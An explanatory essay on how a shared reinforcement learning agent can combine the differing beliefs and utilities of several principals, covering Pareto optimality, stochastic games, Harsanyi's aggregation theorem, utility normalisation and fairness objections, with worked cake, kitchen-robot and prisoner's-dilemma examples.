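# Combining the beliefs and values of several agents in one reinforcement learner

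## Beliefs, utilities and policies: the background

Several parties can share one decision-maker. A couple may own a household robot, an office team may direct one software assistant, and two governments could in principle run an AI system jointly. The theory of such arrangements draws on decision theory, which studies choice under uncertainty, and on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a machine learns from rewards how to act over many steps. Its central question is what the shared machine should maximise when the parties disagree about the facts and also want different things.

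In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asked how one machine should act for several parties, such as a couple with a domestic robot or two nations with a very powerful AI system. He argued that the question matters because parties who cannot agree on how a shared machine should behave will each get their own, which between nations could mean an arms race.

We call the parties the principals and the machine that acts for all of them the shared agent. The oldest proposal is that the agent should maximise a weighted sum of the principals' utilities. A newer one lets the weights change as the agent observes the world. We need a few definitions to state either one exactly.

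### Utility and prior

A utility function assigns each outcome a number so that a principal prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose robot is about to divide a cake between them. Alice's utility is 0 if she gets no cake, 20 if she gets half and 30 if she gets all of it. Bob values his own share in the same way. These numbers describe how each would gamble. Half a cake for certain is worth as much to Alice as a two-in-three chance of the whole, since two thirds of 30 is 20. A fair coin toss for the whole cake is worth only 15 to her, so she would rather have the half.

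Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, set out what a person's preferences must be like for such a function to exist. The person can compare any two prospects, and the comparisons are transitive. Some gamble between the best and the worst of three prospects is as good as the middle one. Equally good prospects can replace each other inside a larger gamble. These assumptions leave the scale open, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the choices it describes. Utilities of 0, 200 and 300 would describe Bob's choices equally well. So the theory does not justify saying that half a cake is worth as much to Bob as to Alice, even though both assign it a utility of 20.

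Calculating expected utility also requires probabilities, and each principal has its own. A principal's prior is its probabilities about the environment before the shared agent has observed anything. For example, Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, while Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares what colour it is. Critch and Russell assume that each principal knows the other's prior and doesn't want to revise their own any further after learning it, so their disagreement is what remains after discussion. This is a strong assumption, and they call it critical.

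### Acting over many steps

A robot makes many choices, and early ones affect what it can observe and do later. At each step it receives an observation and takes an action. Its history is the record of everything it has observed and done so far. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history, and a deterministic policy gives one action probability 1 after each history.

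In most reinforcement learning the designer expresses the aim as a reward, a number the agent receives at each step, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats this as a case of maximising expected utility. Later rewards usually count for less, because a principal multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor, a number below one, for each step of delay. In Murphy's example, with a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 when it is 17 steps away. The factor can also be read as the chance that the process survives each step. Discounting by 0.99 gives the same expected total as adding up undiscounted rewards in a process that has a 1 per cent chance of stopping at every step.

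The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state under each action, and a reward function. Suppose that Alice and Bob's robot also sweeps the kitchen. The floor is clean or dirty, and each hour the robot either sweeps or stays in its corner. If it stays, a clean floor becomes dirty with probability 0.3 and a dirty one remains dirty. If it sweeps, a dirty floor becomes clean with probability 0.9 and a clean one stays clean. The reward is 1 for each hour the floor is clean, minus 0.2 for the noise whenever the robot sweeps. The process is *Markov* because the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy can therefore ignore the floor's history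 and specify an action for each present state, such as "sweep when the floor is dirty and stay when it is clean".

That robot always knows the state of the floor. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, it has to infer the state from observations. The model therefore also includes a set of possible observations and the probability of each one in each state. Suppose the robot's camera shows the floor correctly four times out of five. If the chance of a dirty floor was 50 per cent beforehand, a picture of dirt raises it to 80 per cent by Bayes' rule.

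The resulting probabilities over states form the belief state. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a correctly computed belief state contains all the information in the history that is relevant to the present state of the world, so the agent can base its actions on the belief state alone. The POMDP also makes no distinction between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Driving over to the stain for a closer look is an action like any other, with its own penalties and likely observations. This generality makes POMDPs hard to solve. Murphy describes exact solutions as "wildly intractable", and practical methods approximate them.

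### One principal's outlook as a POMDP

In engineering the transition and observation probabilities usually stand for the way the world works. They can equally well stand for the way somebody *thinks* it works, and this is the step that lets the model hold a disagreement. Critch and Russell write the outlook of principal j as a POMDP:

D_j = (S_j, A, T_j, U_j, O, Ω_j, n)

Here A is the set of actions, O the set of observations and n the number of time steps. These have no subscript because they describe the machine and are the same for every principal. The other components depend on the principal. S_j is the set of states that principal j thinks possible, T_j gives j's transition probabilities, Ω_j gives j's observation probabilities and U_j is j's utility function. Even the sets of states may differ, since Alice's model of the kitchen might include a hidden leak under the sink that Bob's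 leaves out.

For a given policy π, the principal can now work out how likely any course of events is. It multiplies its probability for the first state by three factors for every time step i:

P_j(oᵢ | sᵢ) · π(aᵢ | hᵢ) · P_j(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

The first factor is the probability of the observation in that state, the second is the probability that the policy picks the action after the history hᵢ, and the third is the probability of the next state. Only the second factor is the same for all principals. Averaging U_j with these probabilities as weights gives principal j's expected utility from the policy, EU_j(π).

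In the kitchen example, suppose Alice initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the floor is dirty, and Bob thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. The camera then shows dirt, and Alice moves to 80 per cent and Bob to 50. If Bob thought the camera was as likely to show dirt on a clean floor as on a dirty one, he would stay at 20. How each should update on the same picture depends on the probabilities in their own POMDP.

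The cake example has two versions, which make the same point and give the same expected utilities. In Critch's original, Alice and Bob agree that there is a cake in the room but disagree about the tint the robot's sensors will give it, so their observation probabilities differ. In Critch and Russell's version, they disagree about the colour of the cake itself, so their probabilities for the initial state differ.

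An agent's beliefs about the state can also include uncertainty about the laws of the environment. Murphy notes that an unknown parameter of a model can be treated as a hidden state that never changes. If Alice is unsure whether the floor gets dirty at a rate of 0.3 or 0.6 an hour, the rate becomes part of the state, and her prior assigns a probability to each value.

Critch and Russell define the utility function over the whole sequence of states and do not require it to be a sum of rewards over time steps. It can be a discounted total of hourly rewards, but it can also represent an owner who cares only about the longest unbroken run of clean hours.

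### Pareto optimality and the attainable set

Each principal can now use its own beliefs and values to assign an expected utility to every policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy gives one principal a higher expected utility without giving another a lower one. Some papers, including Critch's first, use a slightly weaker condition, which rules out a policy only if some alternative is better for *everyone*. *The Two Person Bargaining Problem* (Narahari, 2012) presents both conditions. Suppose there were a second cake that Bob cannot stand. A policy that gave Bob the whole first cake and threw the second away would meet the weak condition, because nothing could make Bob better off, but not the strong one, because Alice could have had the second cake without making Bob worse off. From here on, "Pareto optimal" refers to the strong condition.

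With two principals, we can illustrate the definition on a graph. Alice's expected utility is on the horizontal axis and Bob's is on the vertical axis, so every policy is a point. If we ignore the colour of the cake for now, the robot can give it all to Alice, at the point (30, 0), split it, at (20, 20), or give it all to Bob, at (0, 30).

Now let the robot draw a random number before it does anything else, use it to pick one of these policies, and keep to that policy from then on. An even chance between "all to Alice" and "split" gives Alice 25 and Bob 10, which is the midpoint between the two policies. Other chances give the other points on the line between them, because expected utility is linear in probability:

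EU_j(policy π with chance p, otherwise π′) = p · EU_j(π) + (1 − p) · EU_j(π′)

Mixing all three policies can attain any point in the triangle between the three points. Randomising in this way makes the set of attainable utility pairs convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its members. Nash used the same argument for two people bargaining.

Both coordinates move together along the line because both principals accept the same p for the robot's random number, even though they may disagree about everything else. They assign different probabilities to the colour of the cake. If the robot can look at the cake before cutting it, there are nine deterministic policies, one for each pair of responses to red and green. Each cell below gives Alice's expected utility first and Bob's second.

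| | If green, all to Alice | If green, split | If green, all to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| If red, all to Alice | (30, 0) | (29, 18) | (27, 27) |
| If red, split | (21, 2) | (20, 20) | (18, 29) |
| If red, all to Bob | (3, 3) | (2, 21) | (0, 30) |

In the top right cell, Alice's expected utility is 0.9 × 30 = 27, because she believes the cake will be red with probability 0.9. Bob's is also 27, because he believes with the same probability that it will be green. No mixture of the three colour-blind policies gives both of them an expected utility close to 27.

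With randomising, the attainable set is a six-sided figure. Its upper right boundary runs from (30, 0) through (29, 18), (27, 27) and (18, 29) to (0, 30), and the Pareto optimal policies are those whose points lie on that boundary. The even split, which was a corner of the triangle, is now inside the figure.

The attainable set typically has flat sides and corners. Critch and Russell show that in their model it is always a closed convex polytope, where a polytope is a flat-sided figure in any number of dimensions. A similar result holds when one machine has several objectives and a single model of the world. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) reports that mixtures of deterministic policies are then enough to reach every point on the convex outer surface. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves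 that the Pareto optimal points form a continuous surface made of flat pieces for machines that run indefinitely and minimise average costs.

Pareto optimality is still a weak condition. The policy that gives Alice the whole cake whatever its colour is Pareto optimal, at (30, 0), but Bob would be unlikely to agree to it. Critch makes the same observation about a machine that serves only one of two nations. The condition rules out wasteful policies but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones the principals should choose.

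### Before and after the cake is seen

No way of cutting the cake gives both owners more than 20. The point (27, 27) is still possible because each coordinate is an expected value, calculated from a different person's probabilities before anyone has seen the cake.

This way of judging a policy is called ex ante, which Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) explain in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* as "evaluated before the agent has taken any actions". A policy is ex ante Pareto optimal if no other policy makes one principal better off without making another worse off, where each principal judges by its own prior before the agent acts. Judging a policy ex post means looking at the outcomes it produces. Ex post, the colour policy gives (30, 0) if the cake is red and (0, 30) if it is green, while the even split gives (20, 20) either way.

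The two standards can rank the same policy differently. Once the cake's colour is known, no other cut can improve on the even split for one owner without hurting the other. Ex ante, both owners prefer the colour policy, because each expects 27 from it and only 20 from the split. If the cake then turns out red, Bob gets nothing, whereas the split would have given him half. This doesn't mean he reasoned badly, since the colour policy was a good bet by his own probabilities.

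## When several agents can be treated as one learner

So far a single robot has chosen every action, and the only difficulty was that its two owners judged its policies differently. Many arrangements involve several machines, which makes it less obvious that anyone can choose a policy for the whole group. Three models cover the main cases.

Suppose Alice and Bob's robot receives two rewards an hour, one for Alice, who wants a clean floor, and one for Bob, who wants quiet. This is a multi-objective MDP. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, define it by

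(S, A, T, r, n), where r(s, a) = (r₁(s, a), …, r_d(s, a))

It is an ordinary MDP with n time steps, except that the reward is a list of d numbers. There is still one learner.

Now give Alice and Bob a robot each. Each robot chooses its own action, and the next state depends on both choices. The model for this is a stochastic game, also called a Markov game:

(S, A₁, …, A_m, T, r₁, …, r_m, n)

Here A_i is the set of actions open to agent i. T gives the probability of each next state after a joint action, which is a list (a₁, …, a_m) with one action for each agent. Agent i's reward r_i also depends on the joint action. If all the agents have the same reward function (r₁ = … = r_m), the stochastic game is a common-payoff game. Two robots that belong to one owner and share one count of clean hours play such a game.

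People confuse one robot that has a reward for each of its two owners with two robots that have one reward each, because both setups produce two rewards an hour. The first is a multi-objective MDP, in which a single policy chooses everything the machine does, while the second is a stochastic game, in which each learner controls only its own part of the joint action.

### Agents with a common reward

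A common-payoff game has an undisputed best outcome, the highest expected reward that any joint policy can reach. Imagine a central controller that tells every robot what to do. Its action is the whole joint action, so its problem is an ordinary MDP:

(S, A₁ × … × A_m, T, r, n)

Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the controller's optimal value equals the best value that any joint policy of the game can reach, and that some deterministic policy attains it. However, the number of joint actions can be very large. Ten robots with five actions each have almost ten million.

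The result applies to the controller, and robots that learn separately may do much worse. Garrido-Merchán gives an example that we can picture as two robots carrying a wardrobe, each choosing one of three grips. Both robots receive as their reward the number in the table cell for the pair of grips they chose.

| | Grip 1 | Grip 2 | Grip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grip 1** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **Grip 2** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
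| **Grip 3** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A controller picks grip 1 for both robots and collects 10. When the robots learn separately, each starts with a partner that is still trying grips at random. With such a partner, grip 1 earns −3.33 on average, grip 2 earns −4.67 and grip 3 earns 1.33. Each robot therefore moves to grip 3, and they settle on a reward of 4, where neither can gain by switching alone. Their interests never conflicted, but they earned 6 less than the controller because they didn't coordinate.

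The controller must also receive every robot's observations. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two rescuers each receive a signal about which of two doors hides a victim, and each signal is right four times out of five. One signal for the left door raises the probability that the victim is there from 50 to 80 per cent, and two raise it to 94. A rescuer who cannot see the other's signal cannot get beyond 80 per cent and must also guess how the other will act on the unseen signal, so the belief state that sufficed for a single robot is no longer enough.

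### Agents with separate rewards

On paper, a controller can treat any stochastic game in the same way. It chooses joint actions and collects the separate rewards into a list, which gives a multi-objective MDP. It then applies a welfare function, a rule that turns the principals' utilities into one number. With a weighted sum, which is the simplest such rule, the reward becomes

r_w(s, a) = w₁r₁(s, a) + … + w_m r_m(s, a)

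and the problem is again an ordinary MDP. The algebra always works. The obstacle is that agents with different owners have no controller, and each of them learns to raise its own r_i.

Suppose Alice and Bob are neighbours who share a landing. Each has a robot that can sweep the landing or stay in. Alice's reward comes first in each cell. The rewards come from Garrido-Merchán's version of the prisoner's dilemma.

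| | Bob's robot sweeps | Bob's robot stays in |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's robot sweeps** | (3, 3) | (0, 5) |
| **Alice's robot stays in** | (5, 0) | (1, 1) |

If Bob's robot sweeps, Alice gets 5 when her robot stays in and 3 when it sweeps. If Bob's robot stays in, she gets 1 when hers stays in and 0 when it sweeps. Staying in is therefore her best response in both cases, meaning the choice that gives her the most reward given what the other robot does. Bob's situation is the same. The only Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither agent gains by changing its own policy alone, is for both robots to stay in. Each owner then gets 1, for a total of 2, whereas each would get 3, for a total of 6, if both robots swept. Adding the rewards assumes that they are on a common scale, which utility theory does not provide, but each owner would prefer 3 to 1 even without one.

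Better learning doesn't help. If Bob's robot kept to a fixed policy, Alice's would face an ordinary MDP with his robot as part of the environment. When both learn, each one's environment keeps changing, and the usual convergence guarantees no longer apply. The learning task in this game is still easy, because staying in gives a robot more reward whatever the other does, so two competent learners both end up with 1. Economists call the ratio of the best total to the worst equilibrium total, here 6 to 2, the price of anarchy. It measures the loss from separate control even when training works perfectly.

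### Which commitments make it one decision

A controller that weights the owners equally compares totals of 6, 5, 5 and 2, and has both robots sweep. For this to work, each owner must let the controller choose its robot's actions, or bind the robot to its part of one joint policy. Both owners must also accept the same welfare function.

A promise from one side is not enough, because whatever Alice does, Bob's best response is to keep his robot in. If Alice alone commits her robot to sweeping, she gets 0. One-sided commitment can help in other games, such as one Garrido-Merchán works through in which a leader who publicly commits to a randomised policy gets 3.5 instead of 2.

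The owners could instead keep the robots separate and set both to maximise the total. Each robot then scores 6 if both sweep, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does, so sweeping is best whatever the other robot does. This turns the dilemma into a common-payoff game, but the owners would also have to commit to this arrangement. If Bob secretly restored his robot's old reward, it would stay in while Alice's kept sweeping, and he would get 5.

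The weights also matter. If they add up to 1 and Alice's is above 0.6, the controller chooses (5, 0) over (3, 3) and sends only Bob's robot out to sweep. Bob then gets 0, less than the 1 he would have had with no agreement, so he has good reason to bargain over the weights before he signs.

Repeated play can sustain cooperation without any controller. Suppose each robot sweeps until the other fails to, then never sweeps again. With a discount factor of γ, sweeping for ever is worth 3/(1 − γ), while staying in from now on is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Sweeping is at least as good when γ is 1/2 or more. When γ is 0.4, sweeping is worth 5.0 and staying in is worth 5.67. When γ is 0.6, sweeping is worth 7.5 and staying in is worth 6.5. However, staying in for ever is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, so a high γ does not guarantee cooperation.

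Agents that each weight only their own objectives are still playing a game with one another. Each robot might have several objectives, such as a clean landing and a full battery. Lin and colleagues use the Pareto-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent acting alone can improve one of its objectives without worsening another of its own. They prove that these equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria that arise when each agent puts positive weights on its own objectives. The word "Pareto" is easy to misread here, because the condition only considers changes that one agent makes alone. In the landing example each agent has a single objective, and the outcome (1, 1) is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium even though both owners prefer (3, 3). A single controller maximising a weighted sum across the owners would rule out (1, 1).

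### Team and individual, rewards and utilities

The survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019; published in a journal in 2020) sorts these problems by two questions. One is whether all agents receive the same list of rewards or each gets its own. The other is what turns a list into a single number: one utility function for the whole team, a separate function for each agent, or a social-choice rule that weighs the agents' separate utilities. The examples in the table come from this survey.

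| | Team utility | Individual utility | Social-choice utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team reward** | Agents that work for one company | Friends who choose a holiday together | A government that balances traffic delays against costs in road maintenance |
| **Individual rewards** | Omitted as unrealistic | Two commuters who may share a taxi | An auction |

Several agents reduce directly to one learner only when they have both a team reward and a team utility. The survey omits the case of individual rewards with team utility because agents who receive different rewards get different utilities from them, even if their tastes are identical.

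The friends on holiday show that the two questions can have different answers. They all get the same hotel, at the same price and distance from the beach, but they value price and distance differently. Each friend has an agent that decides for them. The agents might look for a stable choice, from which none of them would gain by deviating, or they might negotiate a deal. Rădulescu and colleagues point out that a negotiated policy can be better for everyone than any stable one, "as long as the agents are obligated to follow through". In the landing example, having both robots sweep is such a policy.

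They also describe a special case with one objective for each agent, where an agent's utility is the value of its own objective. This resembles an ordinary game with separate rewards, except that every agent can see the whole list of objectives. The agents can therefore agree in advance on which divisions are acceptable, and at least exclude any policy that is not Pareto optimal. If they also accept a social-choice rule and let one machine carry it out, the result is the shared agent of the previous section, with one reward component for each principal.

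### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xia and Herrmann (2026) measured how much agents gain from coordinated training, using teams of two or three simulated agents in four tasks. Every team had two objectives, to complete the task and to save energy. For most methods, they trained a separate team for each of 21 weightings of these objectives, and they ran everything with three random seeds. Their main score was hypervolume, here the area between a fixed poor result and the trade-offs a method achieved, so higher is better.

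In a task where three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding, agents that learned independently scored 1,223. Agents trained with a central critic, which receives all the observations and estimates the value of each joint action, scored 1,512, although they also acted separately after training. Xia and Herrmann's method, in which each agent also learns private weights that help the team, scored 1,595. Without the private weights, it scored 1,570, so most of the improvement over independent learning came from the central training. The 25-point gain from the private weights is small, given three seeds and a standard deviation of about 20.

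Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a larger benefit from different weights. In their example, two self-driving cars at a junction without lights may crash if both put speed first, and will both wait if both put safety first. They tested two agents that had to cover two landmarks. With equal weights on the landmarks, independent learners succeeded 27 per cent of the time and learners with a shared critic 80 per cent. Agents that learned their own weights came to favour different landmarks and always succeeded. But on one of the combat tasks, this method and the shared critic tied at 97 per cent.

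In both studies the private weights are a means to a common goal. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity*, come closer to the case of agents with different owners, since each of their agents has its own utility function. They ran nine environments with ten seeds each and scored the average of the agents' utilities. In one environment, Catch, agents that knew only their own weights scored 161. Agents whose critics saw everyone's weights during training scored 528, even though each agent acted only on its own information afterwards. Agents that were given everyone's weights both in training and in use scored only 256, so how training used the information also mattered.

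In all three studies, one designer set every reward and trained every agent, so no owner could withdraw an agent or misstate its utility function to get a better deal. The results are evidence that coordination helps when someone can impose it, but the studies did not test whether separate owners would accept it.

### The premise of a single policy

The theory of shared agents assumes that the owners have already agreed on one policy and can enforce it, so none of them can later take back control of part of the joint action. A jointly owned robot comes closer to this than two robots in separate flats, though an owner could still tamper with it.

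The premise allows the principals to disagree about the world. All agents in a stochastic game share one transition function T, but in Critch and Russell's model each principal j has its own T_j. A controller that maximises a weighted sum of expected utilities therefore also needs a rule for whose probabilities to use in calculating them.

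## Fixed weights and Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem about the case where all the principals have the same probabilities. If a group has consistent preferences of its own, and is indifferent whenever all its members are, then it must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, with the same weights in every situation.

### The premises and the proof

The theorem concerns lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. A policy is a lottery in this sense, because it gives every course of events a probability. There are four premises:

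- Each principal's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the conditions for maximising expected utility that we met earlier in Nash's version.
- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
- The principals and the group all use the same probabilities.
- If every principal is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

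One of the axioms, independence, requires that someone who prefers lottery p to lottery q also prefer a coin toss between p and any third lottery r to a coin toss between q and r.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, restates the conclusion for reinforcement learning. If V_j(p) is principal j's expected utility from lottery p, the group's is

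V(p) = c + w₁V₁(p) + … + w_m V_m(p)

The constant c has no effect on choices. The weights don't depend on the state or the policy.

Pareto indifference looks too weak to imply this, since it never applies when the principals disagree. The cake shows how it works. Suppose the robot can also throw the cake away, which is worth 0 to both owners. Compare two lotteries:

- a fair coin toss for the whole cake, worth ½ × 30 = 15 to each owner
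- a ¾ chance of an even split and a ¼ chance of the bin, worth ¾ × 20 = 15 to each owner

Both owners are indifferent between these lotteries, so the group must be too. Let the group's utility be 0 for the bin, a for giving Alice the whole cake and b for giving it to Bob. The group can choose a and b freely, but they determine x, its utility for the split. Indifference requires ¾x = ½a + ½b, so x = ⅔(a + b). If we write a as 30w_A and b as 30w_B, the split is worth 20w_A + 20w_B, which is the weighted sum of the owners' utilities.

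The general argument works the same way. Pareto indifference makes the group's utility depend only on the list of the principals' expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries mixes their lists in the same proportions, and it does the same to the group's utilities because the group maximises expected utility. Only weighted sums plus a constant behave this way. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which later authors corrected. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) prove the theorem by arranging the utilities in a matrix and looking for outcomes, like the split here, whose value the others determine.

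*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) extends the result to small violations, proving that a group approximately satisfies Pareto indifference if and only if its utility is approximately a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

The premise of shared probabilities is more demanding. Suppose Bob came to share Alice's belief that the cake is red with probability 0.9. Giving a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob would then be worth 27 to her and only 3 to him. The robot could do better by ignoring the colour, giving Alice the whole cake with probability 0.7 and otherwise splitting it. Alice would still expect 27, and Bob would expect 6. With their original beliefs, both expected 27 from allocating the cake by colour, and Critch and Russell show that fixed weights fail in that case. Pitis suggests that the agent could use its own probabilities to work out what each principal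 ought to prefer. This restores the premise, but only principals who trust the agent's judgement over their own have reason to accept this approach.

A principal may also be unable to compare some options. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, give each principal a set of utility functions. A principal considers one lottery at least as good as another only if every function in the set agrees. Kurata and Nakamura require that if no principal considers one lottery at least as good as another, the group doesn't either. If there is a pair of outcomes that everyone ranks the same way, the group must then have a set of utility functions too. For every way of picking one function from each principal, the group's set must contain a weighted sum of the functions picked.

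### The weighted sum as a reward

Suppose the principals agree on the transition probabilities and share a discount factor γ, and each one's utility is a discounted total of rewards. We can then move the weights inside the total:

Σ_j w_j E[Σ_t γᵗ r_j(s_t, a_t)] = E[Σ_t γᵗ Σ_j w_j r_j(s_t, a_t)]

The right-hand side is the objective of an ordinary MDP with the weighted reward r_w, so any standard learning method applies, and the learner needs no record of whom it has favoured so far. This step requires all agents to share the same expectation E and discount factor γ. If the discount factors differ, the weights on the rewards change with t, and the reduction fails.

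To apply this to the kitchen robot, suppose Alice gets a reward of 1 for each hour the floor is clean and Bob gets a reward of 1 for each hour without sweeping. With a discount factor very close to 1, only the long-run averages matter.

| Policy | Alice's average | Bob's average | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sweep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sweep only when the floor is dirty | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
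| Never sweep | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The robot should sweep only when the floor is dirty, as long as neither person's weight is more than three times the other's. If Alice's weight is more than three times Bob's, it should sweep every hour, and if Bob's is more than three times Alice's, it should never sweep. The reward we used earlier, 1 for a clean hour minus 0.2 for the noise of sweeping, was also a weighted sum. It gave Alice five times Bob's weight, so the robot should have swept every hour.

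### What a weight means

With equal weights, the totals for the cake are 30 if Alice gets it all, 40 if it is split and 30 if Bob gets it all, so the robot splits it. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten, to 0, 200 and 300, describes his choices just as well, but the totals become 30, 220 and 300, and Bob gets the whole cake. Cutting his weight to a tenth would restore the split.

We therefore can't interpret a weight until we know the scale of the utility it multiplies. Once both scales are fixed, the ratio of the weights is the rate at which the group trades one person's utility for the other's. If Alice's weight is twice Bob's, the group will give up two units of his utility for one of hers. On the original scales, the robot switches from splitting the cake to giving Alice all of it at this ratio.

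Equal weights don't show that a group treats its members equally. If Alice's utility function has a weight of 3, we can triple her utilities instead and write the same objective as a plain sum. Utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. Greaves concludes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of this view.

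We can fix the scales by setting each principal's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1. Half a cake is then worth ⅔ to Bob whichever set of numbers we started from, and the plain sum is higher for the split, at 4/3 to 1. Peitler and Schlag derive this rule from axioms that require the group to be rational, treat its members anonymously and respect their unanimous preferences. The axioms also limit how much other options can affect a comparison between any two.

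The choice of scale can reverse a decision. In one of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a monopolist can either charge students $20 and adults $35 or charge everyone $30. Measured in money, consumers gain $71,250 in total under the separate prices and $82,500 under the single price, so the single price looks better. Now measure each group's gain on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is what the group would gain if the good were sold at cost. Both groups score 0.25 under the separate prices, while under the single price students score about 0.06 and adults about 0.33. If the two groups are equally large, the separate prices give the higher average score.

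Normalising also makes the result depend on which outcomes count as possible. Suppose the robot could also drop the cake on Bob's new carpet, which would be worth −270 to him and 0 to Alice. His scale now runs from −270 to 30, so no cake scores 0.9, half scores 0.97 and a whole cake scores 1. Giving Alice the whole cake now totals 1.9, against 1.63 for splitting it, so Bob loses his half because of an added option that nobody wants.

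Peitler and Schlag argue that some dependence of this kind is right. They borrow an example in which four children would each get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000 if a fifth child were left to die. A bare count of preferences favours the extra toys by four to one. We see how little the extra toy matters to each child only when we compare it with other things that could happen to them, such as dying themselves. Peitler and Schlag offer two versions of the rule, one that takes the range from the options currently available and one that takes it from everything possible in the setting. Under the second, the carpet always counts, even when the robot cannot reach it. Somebody still has to decide what counts as possible, and that decision partly sets the weights.

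### Negative and zero weights

Pareto indifference allows negative weights. A robot that maximised Alice's utility minus Bob's would satisfy the condition, because it would be indifferent whenever Alice and Bob both were. But it would throw away a spare cake rather than let Bob have it. Pitis keeps this weak condition to allow for a sociopath among the principals. If everyone else is indifferent, the group may prefer the opposite of what the sociopath wants.

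Most groups will want to exclude this. If the group must consider one lottery at least as good as another whenever every principal does, the weights can all be zero or more, as Kurata and Nakamura recount. To make them all positive, we need strong Pareto, which also requires the group to strictly prefer the lottery if at least one principal strictly prefers it. In *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, Epstein and Segal (1992) call this stronger version "Harsanyi's theorem".

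If all the weights are positive, every policy that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto optimal in the strong sense, since a change that helped one principal and hurt nobody would raise the sum. If a principal has zero weight, a maximising policy may be only weakly Pareto optimal. In the example with the second cake, which Bob cannot stand, suppose Alice has a weight of 0. The robot gives Bob the first cake, and the sum is the same whether it gives the second to Alice or bins it. Both policies maximise the sum, but binning the cake is only weakly Pareto optimal. Any positive weight on Alice, however small, breaks the tie in her favour.

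Critch and Russell state a Polytope Lemma: a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises a weighted sum with weights of zero or more. As the second cake shows, maximising a sum with a zero weight guarantees only weak Pareto optimality. When the attainable set is a polytope, a designer can require positive weights without excluding any strongly Pareto optimal policy, because each one maximises some sum with positive weights. Even giving Alice the whole first cake maximises such a sum, with weights of 0.7 for her and 0.3 for Bob.

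### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that the group's own preferences should satisfy the independence axiom. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) illustrates his point with two patients who need the same kidney, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. The hospital can toss a coin or simply give the kidney to patient 1.

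| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Toss a coin** | Patient 1 gets it | Patient 2 gets it |
| **Give it to patient 1** | Patient 1 gets it | Patient 1 gets it |

Suppose the kidney has utility 1 for each patient and the patients have equal weights. Tossing the coin gives each an expected utility of ½, while giving the kidney to one patient outright yields 1 for that patient and 0 for the other. The total is 1 in both cases, but most people think the toss is fairer. Under the axiom, a group that is indifferent about which patient gets the kidney must also be indifferent between either outcome and a lottery over the two, so it cannot prefer the toss. An agent that maximises the sum might still toss the coin, since the options are tied, but it would stop if tossing reduced the total even slightly.

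Harsanyi replied in 1975 that accidents of birth and life history are already a lottery over people's talents and troubles, and he saw no reason why a bureaucrat's lottery should be fairer. Epstein and Segal answer that the case for a coin toss applies only when the group is indifferent between the two outcomes. If the natural lottery has already given each person a fair chance, the group may no longer be indifferent, and it doesn't need a second lottery.

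Critics also ask why the hospital should stop at one toss. After the toss, the patients still have equal needs, so the argument for tossing seems to apply again, and again after every later toss. Epstein and Segal reply that the loser has already had a fair chance, and that the group should judge the plan as a whole. In their example, two people toss a coin for a unit of health, worth 10, and share two units of money. To either person, one unit of money is worth 2 and two units are worth 3 in total. To maximise the product of the two expected utilities, the group plans to give each person one unit of money whoever wins, so the winner ends with a utility of 12 and the loser with 2.

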